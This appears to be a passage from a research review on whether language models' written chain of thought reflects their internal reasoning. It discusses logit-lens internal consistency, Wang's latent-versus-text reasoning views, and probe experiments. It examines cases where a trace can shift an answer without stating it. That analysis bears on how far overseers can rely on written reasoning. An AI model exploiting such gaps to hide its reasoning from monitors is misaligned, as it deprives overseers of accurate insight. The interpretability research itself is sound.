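"Internal consistency" comes from Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*. They applied the logit lens to every layer at the token where the model gave its answer, then counted how many layers agreed with the last one. For a model with L layers:

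internal consistency = earlier layers that predict the final answer / (L − 1)

If 27 of the 31 earlier layers in a 32-layer model predict "true" and the model answers "true", the score is 87%. The score uses only activations at the answer, so a trace that favored "true" throughout and one that favored "false" until halfway could get the same score.

The measure is useful for its intended purpose. Xie and colleagues tested four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on true-or-false questions, and correct answers tended to have higher internal consistency than wrong ones. They then sampled 40 traces per question and gave more weight to those with higher scores. This beat the other methods they tried for choosing an answer, with gains of 1.8% to 4.9% depending on the model.

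Xie and colleagues also found that written reasoning lowered internal consistency while it raised accuracy. An early layer is a stage in a calculation that the later layers complete, so its disagreement with them need not be a competing opinion. Xie and colleagues therefore read too much into the layers when they suggest that a model whose layers disagree may not "faithfully say as it thinks". Li and colleagues found that the answer's probability was near chance in early layers and often rose sharply close to the last one. The lens used to read the layers can also be biased. On one logic benchmark, the second-to-last layer of Llama 2 7B gave "true" more than 90% whatever the question was, and Xie and colleagues had to correct for this before they could compare layers.

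### Is the reasoning in the text at all?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should look for a model's reasoning in its activations by default. The paper compares three views of why written reasoning helps. The latent view is that the benefit comes mostly from changes in the activations, and that the text reveals only part of them. The text view is that the benefit comes from the meaning of the written steps, and the compute view is that it comes from extra processing, whatever form that takes. Wang cites one experiment as support for the compute view, in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of reasoning on some tasks.

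These views are difficult to separate because a longer trace changes the text, the activations and the amount of computation at once. Wang therefore compared methods based on each of these, using the same total compute for each method. Activation methods did best on grade-school arithmetic, by 1.9 points. Text methods did best on questions where the model had to follow a written search plan, by 2.3 points, and extra computation did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4 points. No method was clearly best on programming.

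In another test, Wang damaged either the text or a selected part of the activations and left the other intact. Damaging the activations did 4.9 points more harm on the arithmetic problems, while damaging the text did 1.9 points more harm on the questions with a search plan.

These results support a modest conclusion, since the margins are small and each depends on how good the chosen methods were. Wang presents the latent view only as a default with exceptions. Where the reasoning happens is also a separate question from whether a trace reveals changes of answer. If all the reasoning happens in the written steps, they can still move the answer from B to C without mentioning it, as in the shop example. The text could also report such a change accurately when most of the reasoning happens in the activations.

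Part of the disagreement is about whether a chain of thought should help produce the answer or tell the reader how the model reached it. For a problem with many steps, the same text can do both. When a model can recall the answer immediately, it doesn't need written steps, so the text can at best explain the answer after the fact. That explanation might be accurate and useful, but a reader who assumes the steps produced the answer will think the model settled on it later than it did.

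### If the text is part of the computation

One could object to comparing a model's text with its internal answer. Every token a model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the text is part of the computation. On this view, the model has no separate belief for the text to disagree with.

The premise is correct. Xie and colleagues trained probes to predict the right answer from Llama 2 7B's activations, and the probes' accuracy rose with each reasoning step the model wrote. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) gave a model finished reasoning without the sentences that declared an answer. Accuracy hardly changed, falling about half a point on one of the three benchmarks, so useful information was spread through the text. Shuffling the remaining sentences also made little difference. The order that makes a text read as one argument may therefore affect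 the model less than it affects a human reader, at least when the reasoning is already complete.

A sentence can affect the answer without describing its effect. A chess position determines the result under perfect play without displaying it, and a quiet-looking move can reverse that result. Similarly, a model and a partial trace together determine the answer distribution pₖ. The text and the latent answer disagree if the text supports one answer but the model, given exactly that text, is more likely to give another. This can happen even if the model has no belief stored apart from the text.

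The objection does count against some stronger claims. Cox and colleagues ask whether a "pre-committed answer" exists in the model as a distinct thing, since their probes may detect more general ideas such as "implausible". In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, no probe could reliably read the result until the model had written the steps. A forced answer at the start of such a problem may be little more than a guess, and a later change to the calculated result would hardly count as a hidden change of mind.
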